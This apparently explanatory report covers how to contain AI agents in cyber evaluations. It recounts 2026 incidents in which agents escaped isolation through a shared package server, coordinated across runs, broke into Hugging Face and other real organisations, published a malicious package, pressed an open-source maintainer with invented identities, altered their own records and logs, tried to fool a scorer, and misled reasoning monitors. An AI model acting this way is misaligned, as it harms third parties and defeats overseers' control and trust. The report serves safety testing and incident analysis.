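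Shared services need similar care. Different evaluations often share a model proxy or software server, and a service that responds identically to every sandbox may reveal information about other people's work to an agent, as the list of models did at AISI.

### Separation between runs

Each run should start in a clean environment, both for safety and because traces of an earlier attempt could reveal the answer. Inspect and Hawk create a new sandbox for every run. Hawk also gives each sandbox its own disk and network rules, destroys them afterwards, and prevents runs from contacting each other.

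Folders shared with the machine can undermine this separation. An agent that can write to such a folder may be able to change the starting settings of later runs and so weaken their containment. Inspect blocks writable shared folders in Docker sandboxes unless testers explicitly allow them.

Testers also need to separate the agent from the answers. METR advises putting the scoring program and any hidden solutions in a container with no network access. The evaluation program can still reach that container from outside, so scoring works as usual.

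### Monitoring and stopping a run

Strong isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. When companies assessed Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. The barrier that confined the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

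Detailed monitoring can also slow the agent down. One of METR's virtual machine set-ups makes every new program wait until the system has recorded its start. METR found that a simple loop started about 35 programs a second with this wait and about 410 without it. The difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on the task. The same set-up records all traffic in and out, and shuts the virtual machine down after about 8 gigabytes. An agent that downloads many tools during a long evaluation could reach that limit.

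Human approval can stop actions that isolation would allow. METR describes isolation as "the network boundary" and approvals as "the action boundary", and recommends using both for high-risk runs. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. When it put the agent in a sandbox that allowed routine actions, requests fell by 84%. Evaluation staff may be more careful than ordinary users, but nobody can review every command attentively during a fifteen-hour run. It is probably better to require approval only for the few steps that could affect something outside the sandbox.

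Monitoring is of limited use unless someone can act on it. Hawk has one command that ends a run in an orderly way and another that destroys it immediately, and it rejects tasks that would delay a sandbox's shutdown by more than 30 seconds. Someone with the authority to use these commands also has to be on duty. During AISI's own incident in July 2026, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all related evaluations after finding that the agent had acted on a real public project.

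## What went wrong in the AI evaluation incidents of 2026?

In the two weeks from 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their cyber evaluations had acted against real people or organisations. All three were testing with reduced safeguards, and the agents were still trying to finish their assigned tasks. But their containment differed a lot. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, Anthropic thought a contractor had done so, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

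### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that gives an agent software with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers connect to an internal package server, which downloaded software from the internet for them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says these controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

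The first warnings came from training. On 8 May, an agent that needed online files tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board linking runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and internet access that the rules didn't allow.

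The problem appeared in the cyber evaluations a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

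The responders understood fairly well what was happening, so better detection alone would not have changed the outcome that day. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

The agents carried on for another week, and on 4 July their heavy use made the server unavailable. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it, removed the login that runs had shared, and blocked the weak points they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

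The repair removed known flaws but kept the design, in which very capable agents shared a server that could reach the internet. A few minutes after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were back online. They then exploited further flaws in the server that nobody had known about.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They started with user credentials that were already exposed online. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, took private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on another company's storage service and an application a third party was running in the cloud.

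Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network, where agents were taking over more systems. OpenAI investigated and found Hugging Face credentials, and by 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet again, and about nine to connect them with the intrusion.

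OpenAI has since deployed automated systems that monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and it estimates that these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. It had also received an alert two weeks before the breach, and another would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the runs.

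### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs and three versions of Claude. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by the testing firm Irregular.

The evaluations were meant to run in a simulated network with no internet connection, and the agents were told in their prompt that they had none. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open without either knowing, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic says that checking every internet route before the evaluations, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

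The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, agents had trouble reaching their fictional target, a company that shared its name with a real website. They found the real company and broke into its systems, where they obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later said the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One system belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

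Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one in April. It could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while preparing records for an outside review, it found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents found so far involved seven runs and four models.

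### A similar case at Meta

In a statement of 5 August, Meta confirmed a related incident, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta also said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the firm unintentionally made internet access available in a few cases, and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. Irregular says it has fixed the problems.

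The model's identity and the extent of the harm are less certain. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) names the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and ComplexDiscovery treats this as confirmed, but the AI Incident Database lists it as reported and unconfirmed by Meta. The news site The Information reported that the model had altered the affected company's internal environment, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta hasn't confirmed this.

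Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both involved Irregular's environments, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence of how often testers make this mistake. An error by one testing firm can affect every developer that hires it.

### AISI

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an established cyber range with a new one. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break through it. But the agents had open internet access in every run, and AISI had not told them to leave systems outside the test alone.

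Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

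The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped the agents.

AISI detected the activity within three days of the first action, much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI was somewhat lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring that noticed an unusual kind of network traffic. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

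AISI decided to allow internet access when models were weaker, and judged the risk acceptable. It now admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original decision may well have been right for those models, but AISI made the mistake of keeping it for Mythos 5 without reviewing it, which is easy to do when a setting has never caused trouble.

### What kind of failure was each case?

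The AI evaluation incidents of 2026 went wrong in the same three ways as the laboratory accidents described earlier: people misjudged the hazard, a barrier failed, or people noticed a release late.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended containment | No internet; software through a shared internal server | No internet | Open internet; sandbox separate from AISI's own systems |
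| Actual containment | Agents could reach the internet through the server | Open internet | As intended |
| Time to detection | 11 days after agents got back online | About 3 months; about 7 for the fourth incident | Up to 3 days |
| Harm | Private code and data taken from Hugging Face; other accounts misused | Break-ins at real organisations; data and credentials taken | Limited effects; no real-world harm found |
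| Misjudged hazard | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Failed barrier | Yes | Yes, it was never in place | No |
| Noticed late | Yes | Yes | By days |

OpenAI's case involved all three. OpenAI could not have known about every flaw in the package server, but by 5 July it knew that agents had taken the server over once. It misjudged the hazard when it left a rebuilt version within reach of the same kind of agent, and this was arguably a worse mistake than the original design.

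Anthropic trusted a barrier that nobody had checked. The case resembles Dugway's anthrax shipments, where people relied on a certificate instead of an adequate test. Anthropic also concedes that a test range can look low-risk because the companies in it are fictional, so it had partly misjudged the hazard.

These differences affect which precautions would have helped. A simple connection test before the first run would probably have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environments. AISI would have learned nothing new from one, since it wanted the internet to be on. OpenAI's containers might have passed, because they had no direct internet connection.

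### Agents with impossible tasks

No model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI. These are 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The developers had not meant to include impossible tasks. Finding out whether a flaw is exploitable can take a lot of work, so testers may not know whether the task they give an agent is possible.

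When OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks, they usually looked for another way to score instead of giving up. The internal research model behind most of the activity had been trained in ways that encouraged persistence, and some of its training tasks had been accidentally impossible. It was sometimes rewarded for getting around the obstacle by misusing the equipment, which made it more likely to do so again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the model's training runs.

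OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products do, to measure their full capability. It found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so thorough elicitation made the containment problem worse in practice.

Blocked tasks appear in the other cases too. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, agents turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional one. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

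AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. Removing impossible tasks would probably prevent many incidents, but testers can't assume a solvable task is safe.

### How separate runs pooled their work

At OpenAI's request, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company examining how its agents had behaved. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

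Testers intended all of these runs to be isolated. The runs shared only the package server, which didn't hide one user's activity from another. An agent stuck on an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there and posted a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were taking part.

The agents soon began dividing up the work. One with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but would give the group useful information. METR concluded that the group had reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

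The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a misunderstanding about scoring. The agents had quickly found a way to produce valid flags for their tasks without solving them. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, hoping that Hugging Face's files would show how it worked.

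OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. METR's account is probably the better guide to what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, because it traces their reasoning in detail, and many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal.

A made-up example shows why pooling matters so much for containment. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each run has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A single isolated run has a one in a million chance of making all three. With 1,000 isolated runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If the 1,000 runs share what they find, the chance that they make all three discoveries between them is

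(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.99%

Real discoveries aren't independent, and agents waste effort and argue, as METR also observed. But a containment level that is adequate for one run, or for many truly separate runs, can be far too low for a large batch that shares a service. The same thing happened on a small scale in AISI's incident, where one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic saw no cooperation between agents in its incidents.

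METR's review also raises doubts about the records testers use to reconstruct an incident. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

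The review has several limits:

- It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, so the account of the warnings and the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI alone.
- Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
- The reviewers couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate ones.
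- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI intends to have METR review the AISI incident too.

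### Was it the set-up or the model?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, a fault in the model's own behavior. The agents had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they often described the real systems they attacked as part of it. On that reading, Anthropic had misled its own model. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

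By September, Anthropic had revised its assessment. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the agent had been during the incident.

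Anthropic used the same method to recheck the encouraging result from July, in which the internal research model had decided to stop its attack. When restarted, the model continued the attack in most of the new attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

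Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this experiment, that the environment was simulated.

Both readings can be correct. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents. The later assessment matters most to testers who were counting on agents, as a backup, to stop once they realised their targets were real, because Mythos 5 continued despite plenty of evidence that its targets were real.

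The assessment is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate of its monitors. Anthropic tested its own new monitors, which review a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. They caught the other two main incidents, and a separate system that can block actions during a run caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that depends on an agent's reasoning works best when the agent is candid, as OpenAI's agents mostly were.

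AISI has been more cautious about motives. Its analysis found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and it has not reached a conclusion.

### What share of runs went wrong?

Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is more than 1,900 times as high, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative danger of the tests.

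The biggest difference is which runs each organisation counted. All of AISI's runs had open internet access and used the same challenge. Anthropic's total covers many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained access, and most of its cyber environments are meant to be offline. Anthropic hasn't published how many runs actually had an open connection. If that number were 1,000, for example, the share would be 0.6%.

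Anthropic and AISI also counted different events. Anthropic looked for cases of a model breaking into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any distinct action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts, and the most serious attempts it counted failed. Under Anthropic's definition, AISI's share would be much lower and might be zero.

AISI's average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. With a different mix of models, AISI could have reported almost any share from zero to about a fifth. Some agents reused what earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

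OpenAI has not released the number of runs, so the exact share of its agents involved is not available. METR says there were at least tens of thousands of runs. If there were 20,000, about 6% of agents used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. Those percentages would be a poor guide to another batch, since most of the agents that joined did so only because others had already started.

A tester planning an evaluation needs the chance of at least one incident in the whole batch, for a particular model and a particular set-up. AISI's figure for Mythos 5 is the closest available, though it comes from only 43 runs. If another tester repeated AISI's conditions with ten independent runs of that model, the chance of at least one out-of-scope action would be

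1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 90%

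## How well can capability be estimated before testing?

AISI can estimate how Mythos 5 behaves with open internet access because it ran the model 43 times under those conditions. Testers have no such record when they choose containment for a new model. They usually know how its predecessor scored, and may know how much computing power was used to train the new model and how an unfinished version of it performed. They can also extrapolate from the trend across earlier models.

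### Evidence available before the first run

The predecessor's scores are a good guide if the new model is only slightly better, but they can also mislead. Nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggested that its successors would solve it. Sometimes no scores are available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR skips some models. In May 2026, METR's list had no result for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents.

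Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but models of similar size can differ a lot in capability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the internal model more capable. Size also doesn't reflect post-training, the later stage of training that OpenAI says shapes much of a model's behaviour.

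A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its development. Testing an early one gives direct evidence about the new model, but the finished version may be much stronger. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that an early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the April version was far better. Some people who had seen only the early results concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. METR's list also gives a result for an early version, so a tester who looks up the model there may underestimate the version Anthropic released.

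### What a time horizon measures

The best-known trend in AI capability uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six runs at each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

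p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. If *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. So if testers think an expert would need 32 hours to break out of their sandbox, they can't conclude that this model is unable to do so.

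The curve also averages over many tasks, and a model may be much better at some tasks than at others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Evaluators could not tell from its horizon which group a particular break-out would belong to.

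The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so stopping a run after eight hours doesn't limit the agent to work that would take a person eight hours. Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The older set, which had about 230 tasks of at most 30 hours each, had become too easy, and METR had warned that any horizon above 16 hours measured on it was unreliable.

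Models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results offer limited reassurance to anyone planning a cyber evaluation, because hacking usually has a result that can be checked, namely whether the agent got into the system.

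The horizons themselves are quite uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that the choice of tasks alone could often put a horizon off by a factor of two in either direction. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark. Because it failed so few of the long tasks, METR could rule out a low horizon much more easily than a very high one.

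The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the pace of improvement unchanged.

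### How quickly an estimate ages

If testers have only an older model's horizon, they can use the doubling time to bring it up to date:

current horizon = old horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month-old horizon is too low by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

An eight-hour horizon from six months ago would correspond to about 25 hours today. The elapsed time is the gap between the two models' release dates, which may be longer than the time since the measurement was published.

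Changing the doubling time by 10% moves the six-month factor only between about 2.9 and 3.6, but a larger change in pace matters more. Cotra notes that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which would make the factor a little under 2. The pace could also increase further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The 3.6-month doubling time probably reflects some of that acceleration already, but if it fell to 2.5 months, a six-month-old horizon would be too low by a factor of 5.3.

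The formula also assumes that the old measurement was accurate, that the new model is on the trend, and that the work resembles METR's tasks. The trend follows the best public models, so a developer testing an unreleased model may already be ahead of it, and a smaller company may be well behind.

The Opus 4.6 estimate shows how the formula can overshoot. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, nine months of growth at the current pace gives

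12 × 2^(9/3.6) ≈ 68 hours

METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours. The February estimate may have been much too high, since starting from the bottom of its confidence interval gives 30 hours. Or the new tasks may be harder for models than old ones of the same length. In either case, testers shouldn't directly compare horizons from different sets of tasks.

In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought this was much too conservative. Her January forecast was very close to METR's November figure, although she made it with the older tasks in mind.

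Another reason not to treat every doubling as an equal step comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models are well past this easy range, so growth through it is a poor guide to future growth. So far, though, the doubling time has not lengthened.

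### Jumps ahead of the trend

Even a well-measured trend can miss a sudden improvement. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models exploit known flaws. The best models' scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

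If cyber ability grew at the pace of METR's time horizons, seven months of growth would multiply it by about 3.9, with an interval of 1.8 to 12. This conversion is rough because the two scales measure different things, but it suggests that a jump like this can matter as much as using a six-month-old estimate. Testers could easily face both at once.

The jump was in building exploits, which is only part of the skill an attacker needs. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched.

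The jump is still just as important for containment. Earlier models were good at finding flaws but rarely managed to turn them into exploits that could run an attacker's code. When a model improves at the step that was holding it back, an unchanged sandbox with old, minor flaws can become unsafe.

By July, Epoch AI counted GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap above the earlier trend. Two such models within a few months might mean that the trend had become steeper. When the first surprising model arrives, a tester can't tell whether it is a one-time leap or the start of a steeper trend, but the containment still has to hold for that model.

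### Why test scores come out too low

Testers often run a few small trials before the full evaluation. Those trials, and the published scores of earlier models, tend to understate what a model can do.

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason that tests underestimate capability. Before measuring a model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. A quick trial skips most of this. Even a careful evaluation can stop too early, as in AISI's capture-the-flag tests, where the models were still improving when they ran out of tokens.

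Reasoning effort has a similar effect. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack used far more of it than OpenAI's public products do, so scores from those products would not have been a good guide to what the agents could do.

The way testers count attempts matters too. AISI reports average success over single attempts on its cyber ranges, while OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 is

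1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

A barrier has to withstand every run in a batch, so a single-attempt score of 5% can understate the risk of a breach. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that attempts at the same task are often far from independent, so the chance that at least one run succeeds could be much lower than an estimate that assumes independence. It could also be higher if the runs can share what they find.

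Saturated benchmarks hide differences between strong models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the highest achievable score, which may be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym because so many of its targets probably can't be exploited. A score of 60% there looks mediocre but is about 92% of that maximum. Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the two models look more alike than they were.

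AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Testers who had only the challenge results would have missed much of the improvement.

A very hard benchmark creates the opposite problem, because every weaker model scores zero. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's older cyber ranges, every earlier model failed all ten attempts, and then Mythos Preview succeeded in three. Zero successes in ten independent attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Meta's Muse Spark scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. A Meta model, possibly a newer version of Muse Spark, later exploited a flaw in a real third-party service.

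### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, for example to avoid restrictions on its release. Better prompting and more tokens might not correct the score then.

METR checked whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming before its release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show that the results were not misleading. This is useful evidence about one model, but it does not estimate how much a model that did hold back could lower its score.

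The method works only if the model's written reasoning reliably reflects why it acts. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. These results show that testers can't determine whether a model held back in a capability test just by asking it or reading its reasoning, though neither result shows that Mythos 5 itself held back.

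Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened with Anthropic's newer models in the company's simulated incident. Testers may therefore see more or less misbehaviour than they would in a real setting, depending on what the model infers from the test.

### Why capability is a poor guide to behaviour

The capability behind the Hugging Face attack was not a great surprise. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Epoch AI argued that published benchmarks and expert assessments had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards disabled. That argument is easier to make in hindsight, but the results it relied on were public before the attack. AISI, for instance, had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network.

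OpenAI had not anticipated that its agents would attack another company to do well on a benchmark. That is a matter of propensity. There had been some warning of this too. AISI had reported that a model given an accidentally impossible cyber task tried to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure and set off a security alert.

Propensity can change with the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI doesn't report their effects separately, so it isn't clear how much testers could lower the rate with a better prompt alone.

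A low rate of misbehaviour in a released product is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in an evaluation without the production set-up. Suppose an agent compromises infrastructure in one of every 10,000 runs with that set-up. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one compromise is about 10%. If the rate is 100 times higher without the set-up, at least one compromise is almost certain in the same number of runs.

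OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The messages were certainly unusual, but long runs and tasks that may have no solution are common in cyber evaluations, so testers should expect to create much of that combination in their own tests.

Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before release, but it acknowledges that those audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder misalignment but had not learned how serious it could become in a long cyber run. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical, and Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for credentials.

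The audits had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one, along with other tests based on the incidents, and Mythos 5 does worse on them than the other models. Testers who use the new audits will probably catch a repeat of the same behaviour. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain, and says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is still an open problem.

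Two models with similar capability can behave differently. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both take over AISI's simulated network, but Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope much more often in AISI's July incident. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one GPT-5.6 Sol case, but it is enough to show that a tester can't safely infer a new model's propensity from its benchmark scores or from another company's model.

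### How wide is an honest range?

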